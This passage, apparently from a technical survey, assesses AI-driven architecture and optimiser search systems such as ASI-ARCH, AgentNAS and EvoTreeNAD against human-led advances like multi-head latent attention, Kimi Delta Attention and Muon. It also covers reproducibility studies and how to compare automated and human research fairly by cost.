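| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| Average of five ASI-ARCH designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 | 16.18 |

The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, sends each word's signal along several parallel paths, some for nearby words and others for the wider context. Its gates open and close independently, so using one path more does not require using another less.

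FusionGatedFIRNet beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, the strongest human-designed network in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. The claim of nearly three times Mamba2's gain comes from comparing these two margins. FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over Mamba2 is 0.63 points. The best of five results also benefits from luck, and the average lead of all five over Mamba2 is only 0.22 points. On the six new benchmarks, the best design's lead over DeltaNet falls to 0.25 points.

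These differences are hard to tell from noise, because Xu and colleagues report one score per model without error bars. One of the new benchmarks, QA4MRE, has only 120 questions, so a single answer changes the six-benchmark average by 0.14 points. On the seven benchmarks used at both sizes, the baseline Gated DeltaNet was 0.94 points ahead of the other baseline, DeltaNet, at 340 million parameters but 0.88 points behind at 1.3 billion. Because the gap between two established designs can shift this much, a gain of 0.97 points in a single run is weak evidence of a better design.

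Perplexity gives stronger evidence because it averages over every word of a long text. All five designs had lower perplexity than all three baselines, although one was only 0.01 below Mamba2. The best design's improvement is probably real at this size.

However, the five designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, processed prompts at little more than half its speed, and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the time they took to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have trained on 18 to 22 billion. A fair test for a layer meant to save computation would give every model the same training time and repeat each run with several random seeds.

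When ASI-ARCH and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for evolving programs, each made 120 attempts with the same language model, ASI-ARCH produced usable designs 37.4% of the time and OpenEvolve 8.3%. ASI-ARCH also reached a lower loss (4.10 compared with 4.35). A language model traced 48.6% of the ideas in the 105 designs to the library of papers and 44.8% to earlier experiments, and classified 6.6% as original. Most of the successful designs combined familiar parts, especially gates and convolutions.

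Xu and colleagues also had the system turn its findings into rules and apply them to other kinds of network. A network called GLA improved by 2.05 points, but Mamba2 gained only 0.35 and a third network, HGRN2, 0.14. The improved GLA reached 47.60, slightly below the original Mamba2's 47.84 in the same experiment. Two shorter reruns of the search ended with similar fitness scores, so the search is fairly repeatable, but another run might not find a design as good at 1.3 billion parameters.

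### AgentNAS: a language model builds the search space

ASI-ARCH uses language models throughout the search. AgentNAS, which Jeong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses a language model to write a starting design and a search space, then runs a conventional search.

In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, with a training recipe for each. The software trains each network for 30% of the planned epochs, up to one hour, and Claude uses the results to propose new ones. After at most 160 trials, the software fully trains the eight best networks, and the one that does best on validation data becomes the seed.

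In the second phase, the model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. An alternative usually replaces a whole block of the network. In an early experiment, a separate slot for every operation had produced up to 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to search. Some slots start empty so the search can add an operation between blocks, and one slot changes the learning rate. Regularized evolution then tries up to 160 combinations.

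Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on the ten tasks of NAS-Bench-360 and on seven from Unseen NAS, a set of unusual tasks such as predicting the results of chess games. The full system beat the best published baseline on 11 of the 17 tasks, and the seed alone beat it on 10. The full system also beat the expert design on all ten NAS-Bench-360 tasks, whereas the earlier DARTS-type search had done worse than the expert design on seven of them.

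However, AgentNAS's networks were often much larger than the experts'. On satellite images, its network had 54.7 million parameters and the expert design had 0.48 million. Jeong and colleagues therefore repeated three tasks with AgentNAS limited to the size of the networks from the DARTS-type search. It still beat that search on all three, and on two of them its smaller networks did better than its larger ones.

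These results come from one run per task. On six tasks, the whole process was repeated with ten seeds. The table shows the average error, where lower is better.

| Task | Best published baseline | Seed from the language model | After the conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (photographs projected onto a sphere) | 48.23% | 47.42% | 45.21% |
| CIFARTile (how many kinds of object four pictures show) | 7.72% | 10.34% | 9.09% |
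| Chesseract (results of chess games) | 31.17% | 36.59% | 34.59% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals) | 6.37% | 8.10% | 8.21% |
| Darcy Flow (movement of a fluid, relative error) | 0.0080 | 0.0057 | 0.0066 |
| Language (which language a word is from) | 2.08% | 1.64% | 2.10% |

The conventional search significantly improved results on the first three tasks but made the average slightly worse on the others. After a strict correction for testing six tasks, only the gain on Chesseract would remain significant. On Spherical, the improvement was 6.4 points in the single run in the main results but averaged 2.2 points over ten seeds.

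According to the ablations, the method's performance came mostly from the language model. Random search did about as well as evolution within the space the language model had built, winning on three of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, random search reached an error of 11.28% in that space with 160 trials, compared with an error of 69.10% in the human-designed einspace with 1,000 trials. The language model thus supplied a search space with many good architectures, as people had done for DARTS.

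Training recipes still matter. On CIFARTile, the error of the language model's first network was 69.64%. It fell to 57.23% when the model could change only the recipe, and to 11.20% when it could change the network as well. But on Spherical, most of AgentNAS's lead over einspace disappears when both use the same recipe. The best einspace network had an error of 66.37%, while AgentNAS's final network had 38.71% with its own recipe and 58.83% with the one used for einspace.

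For the Unseen NAS tasks, Jeong and colleagues gave the language model only the shapes of the inputs and outputs, the loss and the measure of success, so its good results cannot come simply from recognising a famous benchmark. It could inspect the data, but correctly identified only the chess task. Describing the tasks to the model did not always help. The error fell from 3.53% to 1.03% on a digit-multiplication task but rose from 31.39% to 35.34% on chess.

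Weaker models could design a seed, or starting design, but sometimes failed to build a usable search space. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's seed had an error of 2.44% on Language, but the network the search produced had an error of 52.88% because some of the alternatives the model wrote were defective.

The 17 main runs cost about $988 in total, including $220 for the language model.

### EvoTreeNAD: choosing which line of designs to continue

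*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a search that starts without any design. One language model suggests ideas, and another turns each idea into a complete network. Every network that trains successfully joins a family tree as a child of the design it was modified from.

The main choice in EvoTreeNAD is which branch to extend. It rates each branch by averaging only the best 10% to 20% of its scores. Suppose branch A has produced one network with a score of 0.9 and nine with 0.5, while branch B has produced two with 0.8 and eight with 0.2. A has the higher top score and the higher overall average (0.54 compared with 0.32), but B has the higher average over its best 20% (0.8 compared with 0.7). A branch can therefore rate highly despite many failures, but one lucky success is not enough.

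Each design can have only a limited number of children. The search starts from the root of the tree and follows the best-rated branch until it reaches a design with room for another child. It starts from the root again each time, so it can return to a neglected branch if its first choice stops producing good networks.

Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives on CIFAR-10, with three runs of 100 iterations each:

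| Strategy | Accuracy in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Generate every network from scratch | 96.94%, 96.59%, 96.60% | 96.71% |
| Always continue from the best child | 96.34%, 96.92%, 97.06% | 96.77% |
| Rate a branch by its overall average | 96.81%, 95.66%, 96.49% | 96.32% |
| Rate a branch by its best scores | 97.39%, 97.26%, 97.11% | 97.25% |

All three EvoTreeNAD runs beat the best run of every alternative. Continuing from the best child was barely better than starting over each time, so repeated revision helped little without a good way to choose what to revise. Three runs per strategy is a small sample, but the comparison is fairer than one between results from different papers.

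EvoTreeNAD's best network had an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 after a search that took 0.63 GPU-days. The best conventional result in the comparison was 2.08%. The gap is three images in 10,000, which is smaller than the variation between training seeds. Yu and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers but trained their own networks for 500 epochs with strong data augmentation. Yang and colleagues had shown that the training recipe can change accuracy on this dataset by over 3 percentage points, so the result does not establish that the new architecture is better. The comparisons on medical images have the same weakness, and some also use different image sizes.

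The search produced a lot of broken code. When gpt-oss-20b wrote networks directly, 18.2% of its attempts failed the initial checks. When it implemented ideas proposed by GPT-4.1, 37.5% failed, but the best network from each search run scored slightly higher on average after brief training. More ambitious ideas may be harder to implement. Rejecting a broken program usually takes little compute, and each search run of 100 iterations took only 0.27 to 0.37 GPU-days.

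### What people still supply

| | ASI-ARCH | AgentNAS | EvoTreeNAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Better linear attention | 17 existing benchmark tasks | Image classification |
| Starting design | DeltaNet, with notes on about 100 papers | None | None |
| Score | A formula that includes a language model's opinion | Validation results | Validation results, sometimes with a small bonus for compact networks |
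| Scale | 20 million, 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters | Up to 320 trials of at most one hour each | 80 to 300 iterations of short training |

ASI-ARCH needs the most human preparation, but part of it can be automated. When GPT-5.5 selected and summarised the papers, a short search reached a raw fitness of 2.55 out of 3, compared with 2.52 using the human-curated library. This difference is smaller than the 0.09 difference between the two reruns that used the human-curated library.

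AgentNAS and EvoTreeNAD don't need a starting design because the language model has already learned about many published networks from its training data. EvoTreeNAD's instructions also suggest a typical width and depth, and warn about overfitting. They omit the dataset's name but describe it as about 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, which is enough to identify it as CIFAR-10. A search "from an empty root" therefore starts without supplied code but still uses human knowledge.

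EvoTreeNAD leaves the final training recipe to people, while AgentNAS lets the language model choose the optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs. But people still decide how much computing each trial can use. In AgentNAS, about 38% of the successful short runs used nearly all of their one-hour limit, so the limit may have put designs that train slowly at a disadvantage.

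## How human teams improve architectures

Human teams also search for better architectures, and they found the Transformer and DeltaNet this way. They get ideas from mathematical arguments, failures they have diagnosed in existing models, and the limits of their hardware. They test an idea with ablations on small models. If it helps, they try it on larger models, and a few ideas reach a full-scale training run. Rival teams then decide whether to adopt the design, and some repeat the ablations first.

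If the results are disappointing, a team can widen its search space, but it can also choose a new measure of success or decide that it was solving the wrong problem.

### Multi-head latent attention

For each token, an attention layer computes a key, which is used to calculate the token's relevance to later tokens, and a value, which holds the information those tokens receive. The cache stores both. If a layer has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of this calculation, and each key and each value contains 128 numbers of 2 bytes each, the cache stores 2 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token for that layer.

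Designers first reduced the size of this cache by letting several attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be without sharing. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), models that share keys and values perform worse than models with standard attention.

The Chinese company DeepSeek asked a different question, which was whether the cache needed to contain keys and values at all. Its multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short vector c for each token, from which the layer can reconstruct the keys and values of all the heads:

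$$c=W_D\,h,\qquad k=W_K\,c,\qquad v=W_V\,c$$

Here h is the layer's input for that token, and the matrices W are learned. To compare a query q with the key, the layer needs only their product:

$$q^{\top}k=q^{\top}W_K\,c=(W_K^{\top}q)^{\top}c$$

The software can therefore multiply the query by W_K once and compare the result directly with every stored c, without rebuilding any keys.

This conflicted with rotary position encoding, the usual way of representing how far apart two tokens are. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which puts a rotation between q and W_K. The rotation differs for every distance, so one multiplication no longer works for all the stored tokens. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, describes the solution, which is to carry the position separately in a small additional key.

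DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 numbers for c and 64 for the additional key, which take up 1,152 bytes per token in each layer. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that standard attention would need 57 times as much. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 KB per token over all its layers, while LLaMA-3.1 405B, which shares keys and values among heads, needs 516 KB. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 GB compared with 52 GB.

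The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes MLA's performance as comparable to that of standard attention. Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor of DeepSeek, has built MLA into its Kimi models, which is further evidence of this.

### Mixing linear and full attention

MLA's cache is small but still grows with every token, unlike the fixed-size memory of linear attention, such as DeltaNet's matrix S. Researchers improved DeltaNet by giving it better control over what it forgets. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1 before each update, so old entries fade. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) uses a separate number for each dimension of the key. In *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), the update is equivalent to

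$$S\leftarrow SD+\beta\,(v-SDk)\,k^{\top}$$

where D is a diagonal matrix of these numbers. If they are all equal, the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet, and if they are all 1, to DeltaNet. With a single number of 0.9, only 12% of any entry remains after 20 tokens. With separate numbers of 0.99 and 0.5, the memory keeps 82% of what it stored in one dimension and almost nothing in the other.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) tested KDA in a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Three of every four attention layers used KDA and the fourth used MLA, which made the cache up to 75% smaller than with MLA in every layer and text generation up to six times as fast at a million tokens. When trained with the same recipe, the all-MLA model scored 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions, while a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9 and the KDA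 hybrid scored 51.0. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from KDA's finer control of forgetting.

Another team has since repeated the comparison with Gated DeltaNet. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points. The team then adopted KDA with the same ratio of three linear layers to each full attention layer. The Qwen3.5 models also use this ratio, but with Gated DeltaNet.

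*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) started from theory, arguing that a network able to express more kinds of computation should need less data to reach a given loss. To test this, its researchers trained Transformers and hybrids of several sizes under the same conditions and fitted a standard formula to the losses:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

In this formula N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The hybrid had a lower B than the Transformer, but their exponents were statistically indistinguishable. This corresponds to the hybrid needing less data by the same factor at every scale. For example, if b were 0.3, a hybrid with a 10% lower B would reach the same loss with 0.9^(1/0.3) = 0.70 times the data.

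The company MiniMax reached the opposite conclusion about hybrids. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a different form of linear attention. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that the hybrid matched full attention in small-scale tests and on the benchmarks of the time, but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. The team developed new metrics for this weakness and kept revising the hybrid, but chose full attention for a later model, M2.

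MiniMax also tested a hybrid in which some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* reports that the hybrid and full attention both scored 99 on two retrieval tasks at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 72 on a word-counting task and full attention scored 90. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. A search that had tested only the shorter texts would have found no reason to reject the hybrid. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the hybrids also worked poorly with existing software, and that MiniMax then turned to another way of reducing the computation attention requires.

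MiniMax had tested different mechanisms, so these results do not show that KDA would have the same weakness. Moonshot later used KDA in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, after solving a numerical problem described in *Kimi K3*, a set of independent research notes. KDA processes tokens in blocks, and the fast method divides by the product of all the decay factors so far. If the memory halves at every token, the result exceeds the largest number in the 16-bit format FP16 after 16 tokens. Kimi Linear avoided this overflow by using slower calculations. For K3, Moonshot changed how it parameterised the decay, which improved hardware use tenfold, according to the notes.

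### Muon, from a blog post to a trillion parameters

Adam and Lion update each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in a 2024 blog post, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It keeps a running average M of the gradients, which has a factorisation

$$M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The diagonal entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly M acts in different directions. Muon leaves out Σ and updates the weights with UVᵀ. If M would change the weights by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon changes them by the same amount in both, so a few directions cannot dominate the update.

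Computing this factorisation is slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications. In a simple version, each round replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. This changes every singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a faster variant and stops after five rounds.

Moonshot had to change Muon before using it on large models. The typical entry of UVᵀ gets smaller as the matrix grows. It is about 1/16 for a matrix of 256 rows and columns but 1/64 for one of 4,096, so the same learning rate has a weaker effect on larger layers. The company's researchers therefore used this update, as given in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026):

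$$\Delta W=-\eta\cdot 0.2\sqrt{\max(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}\;UV^{\top}$$

The square root cancels the effect of matrix size, so the typical change is 0.2η in every matrix. This is similar to the typical change under AdamW, so people can reuse learning rates they have tuned for AdamW. Moonshot also added weight decay. *MuonAll* (2025) describes the first large test, a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot then used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

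Muon also benefited from luck. *Dion3* (2026) points out that the software of the time stored weights in a way that suited Muon, and that Kimi's mixture-of-experts design kept most matrices small. *Dion* (2025) estimates that Muon's extra calculations would have become a bottleneck in training Llama 3 405B, whose matrices are much larger.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports tests on hybrid models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. The Muon optimiser matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size, and its advantage grew with larger batches. However, one kind of convolution inside the Mamba layers trained better with AdamW. Muon's benefit therefore depends partly on the architecture.

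### What happened to the claimed speed-ups

Moonshot's researchers reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. Inventors of several other optimisers also claimed to double the speed of training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims by tuning AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. They changed one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped, and repeated this for different amounts of data and for models of up to about 500 million parameters. For the largest models (1.2 billion parameters), they extrapolated the best settings. They defined the speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a rival's final loss, divided by the number the rival used.

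No rival optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had used an AdamW recipe from GPT-3 whose learning rate was far too low for a small model. Raising the learning rate doubled AdamW's speed on a model of 100 million parameters, a gain as large as that claimed for most rivals. Using the same settings for every optimiser is also unfair. Lion, the optimiser found by evolutionary search, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, and even then was only about as fast as AdamW.

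The best optimisers, including Muon, all treated weights as matrices. But their advantage over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark results. AdamW averaged 67.15 over ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98. Wen and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Later work disputes that trend. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes the shrinking gains to settings that people had not adjusted properly for model size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, a 2026 sequel to the study by Wen and colleagues, replaces weight decay with Hyperball, which keeps the size of each weight matrix constant.

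| Comparison with AdamW | Model size | Muon's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's original claim | 400 million to 1.5 billion | About 2× |
| Wen and colleagues | 100 million to 1.2 billion | 1.4×, falling to 1.1× |
| *Hyperparameter Transfer* | 190 million to 1.4 billion | About 1.4× throughout |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers II*, weight decay | 1.2 billion | About 1.1× |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers II*, Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2× to 1.3× |

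With Hyperball, Muon also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though people chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand. Muon probably helps, but by much less than a factor of two, and nobody has established how its advantage changes with size.

Batch size also affects how optimisers rank. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked the optimisers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues suggest this was largely because that paper's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and noisy gradients favour optimisers designed to average out noise.

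Claimed improvements to Muon itself have had similar problems. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a new way of scaling Muon's weight decay. About 90% of the gain on small models disappeared once the ordinary version was tuned equally well, although the remaining gain grew with model size.

### Re-testing published changes to the Transformer

Architectural improvements have also been hard to reproduce. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt a wide range of published changes in one codebase. They trained every variant with the same hyperparameters and matched most of them to a 223-million-parameter baseline in either size or computation. Of the 51 variants they reported, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, but only seven of those used the same number of parameters and operations. The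 seven were five gated activations such as SwiGLU, a simpler form of normalisation, and a deeper, narrower network.

Some of the 15 gains may be due to chance, since the smallest was 0.004 and each variant had only one full-length run. The Evolved Transformer, a product of automated search, was not among the 15. It had a slightly higher loss than the baseline (1.863 compared with 1.838) and ran more slowly. On English–German translation, the task used in its search, the two performed almost equally well.

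Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. A stronger objection than faulty code is that each change might have needed its own hyperparameters, as optimisers do. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed poorly, and closed about 60% of its gap to the baseline. They also argue that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. That is a sensible standard for deciding what to adopt, but it can lead researchers to underestimate what a design could achieve.

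Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They tested 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters (their count of 20 includes the baseline) and ran the baseline three times to measure the noise. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one useless change would pass by luck, so they also applied a stricter threshold. Six changes seemed to help, and two passed the stricter test. One of these, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three random seeds.

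The choice of measure could also hide failures. A variant called Sigmoid Attention had a loss only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 16 percentage points lower. A search that used loss alone would have ranked it close to the baseline.

Another result conflicts with industrial practice. Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, lowered average accuracy by 6 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Yet Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) names Attention Residuals and KDA as the two architectural changes on which the model is built. Zhao and colleagues tested one variant in an ordinary Transformer, without tuning it separately. The drop in accuracy could be due to that variant, the training recipe or the smaller scale, and nobody has separated these possible causes.

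### Where algorithmic progress came from

If most published changes help little, it is not obvious how training became so much more efficient. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms for language models made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular innovations by measuring how many times as much compute an old method needs to match a new one.

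On small models, the tested changes, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous estimates for innovations that could not be tested, the total stayed below 100 times.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at scale. As Gundlach and colleagues trained larger models, the LSTM's disadvantage grew from about 8 times the Transformer's compute at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−α) for the old method and C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute. The new method's advantage then grows as

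$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The advantage is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but if α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, it grows 16-fold when compute grows a million-fold. In the experiments, Transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs, and the later changes to Transformers hardly affected the slope.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute and estimate that replacing LSTMs with Transformers produced a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

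Small experiments can also mislead researchers about how to balance model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow together. Later studies traced the 2020 error partly to the small models the OpenAI researchers had studied.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in either slope would change it considerably, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in training data, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, though other work they cite suggests that the 2024 estimate may be about ten times too high. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore better supported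 than the exact share of progress it explains.

### Choosing ideas on small models

People and automated searches both select most ideas by testing them on small models. A design can do well in these tests and then lose its advantage in larger models, as HybridNorm did when it failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Testing the best candidates on larger models catches this problem. In the search that produced Lion, this step helped to reject programs that suited only small tasks.

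The opposite mistake, rejecting a design that would be better at larger scale, is harder to catch because the rejected design is never tested again. Suppose a new architecture has 20% more reducible loss than the old one in a small test, but its loss falls as C^-0.10 instead of C^-0.08, where C is compute relative to that test. The new architecture catches up when C^0.02 = 1.2, at about 9,100 times the compute of the small test, and is better beyond that. A search that ranks designs by their small-scale scores would discard it, as would a team that trusted the same ablation.

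Measuring the slope could reveal such a design earlier. In this example, ten times the compute would reduce the new architecture's disadvantage from 20% to about 15%. An automated search could reward that trend instead of the score at one size, but it would have to train every candidate at several sizes, carefully enough that noise and poor tuning did not hide the trend. A human team can also keep working on an idea because it has a theoretical reason to expect better scaling, although that reason can be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues point out that, for either kind of search, limited compute makes the most valuable improvements harder to discover as well as to use.

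## Comparing automated search with human teams

An automated search can beat a human design because it found better ideas, or because it had more compute, better-tuned settings or an easier test. These other advantages can be large, as the gains from retuning AdamW showed, so comparisons have to control for them.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives automated search and human teams the same budget. Money is the better unit for that budget because it covers processors, language-model fees and salaries. Measuring only wall-clock time favours software, which can run hundreds of experiments at once, while measuring only processor time favours people, who can think for a week without using any. One side may also improve quickly and then stall while the other starts slowly, so a good comparison includes results at several budgets.

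The automated system and the human team should also start with the same code and literature. ASI-ARCH, for example, had the advantage of starting with DeltaNet and a library of human papers. A language model's training data may also contain the winning solution, so recent or unpublished problems are the safest tests.

The automated search and the human team should have the same number of trials for tuning their methods. The final test should use tasks on which neither has received scores, because a search can fit itself to a test through the scores, even without seeing the answers.

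The full cost of a discovery also includes failures and human work:

$$\text{cost}=p\,(C_{\text{final}}+C_{\text{failed}})+w\,(H_{\text{design}}+H_{\text{running}})$$

Here C is compute, p is its price, H is hours of human work and w is the hourly wage. H_design includes the time people spend building the search space, the training tasks and the scoring system. Papers on automated search usually report C_final and sometimes failures within that search, but not earlier searches or human hours. The human record is even less complete, since most failed ideas never become papers. Narang and colleagues found that even among published changes to the Transformer, only 15 of 51 beat their baseline.

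### How much did DiscoRL's discovery cost?

The DiscoRL team reported that Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per Atari game, and compared this with three ordinary experiments on the 57-game benchmark. An ordinary experiment trains an agent for 200 million steps on each game, so three use 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. The team argued that the search was more efficient than human research, which usually takes many more experiments as well as the researchers' time.

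However, steps of experience are a poor measure of compute:

| | LPG | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 16 (TPUv2) | 1,024 (TPUv3) | 2,048 (TPUv3) |
| Hours | 24 | 64 | 60 |
| Core-hours | 384 | 65,536 | 122,880 |

Disco57's search used about 3.4 times as many steps as LPG's but 171 times as many core-hours, on newer cores. Each step therefore took about 50 times as many core-hours. Disco57's agents were larger and learned from images, and the outer loop backpropagated through 20 updates instead of five. An ordinary Atari experiment has no outer loop, so three such experiments would need less compute than one discovery run with the same agents and the same number of steps.

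The outer loop also needs more experience to evaluate the updated agents. In his small replication, Gaspard used 181.8 million steps to train agents and another 43.0 million, or 19% of the total, to evaluate them. His run took about 616 GPU-hours, but he warns against comparing this figure with DeepMind's core-hours because the hardware and workloads differ.

The comparison with three experiments also leaves out earlier attempts and the tuning of the outer loop. If a team tries three values for each of four outer-loop settings, changing one setting at a time, it needs nine discovery runs. At full length, these would use as much experience as 27 ordinary experiments. DeepMind's ablations needed further discovery runs, but those runs tested the method and were not needed to find the rule.

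The largest omission is probably human work. The comparison does not count the design work people did in the seven years between the 2018 paper on meta-gradients and DiscoRL. But human-designed rules also have a long history. MuZero, for example, builds on decades of research into planning and value functions, and nobody has added up the failed experiments behind it.

The claim is therefore reasonable for one run of a finished discovery system, but it does not show that automated discovery takes fewer resources overall. A direct test would give a human team the same games, networks and compute as the search, then compare the resulting rules on held-out environments. The DiscoRL experiments compared finished rules instead.

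### RE-Bench in 2024

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave people and AI research agents the same tasks in RE-Bench (2024). The benchmark has seven automatically scored machine-learning engineering problems. 61 human experts made 71 attempts at them, each lasting eight hours. One was an architecture problem, which was to build a language model without operations such as division and exponentials. Others included speeding up a program and predicting the best settings for a large training run.

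With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. Which side scored higher therefore depended on the time budget, and this still matters for later comparisons, although the scores themselves are now mainly of historical interest because the agents used 2024 models.

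### Two searches that tested architectures and update rules

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on two problems closer to the usual subjects of meta-search. Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each ran a separate search for ten rounds. Each model proposed a batch of ideas, wrote the code and received the results, then combined successful ideas or tried something different.

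The first problem was to improve GRPO, an update rule that trains language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Like PPO, GRPO also limits how far each update can move the policy. Claude Sonnet found that a simpler rule without this limit worked better in this setting:

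$$\Delta\theta\propto\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{answer}_i)$$

With further tuning, this rule raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford graduate course, working on the same problem with the same limit on training time, had reached 68.8%.

The search won by only 0.6 points, and it could choose the best of 500 ideas by their scores on the same validation questions. Si and colleagues also sorted the ideas into hyperparameter changes, which only altered existing settings, and algorithmic changes, which needed new code:

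| Search on GRPO | Best hyperparameter idea | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | 50.2% | 60.0% |

Only Claude Sonnet beat the best student, and its winning idea was in the hyperparameter category. This is stronger evidence that a model can tune an update rule well than that it can invent a better one.

The second problem came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants can change almost anything, including the architecture and the optimiser. Claude Opus's best program combined architectural changes, tuning and averaging of the model's weights. It cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record as of December 2025 was 2.1 minutes.

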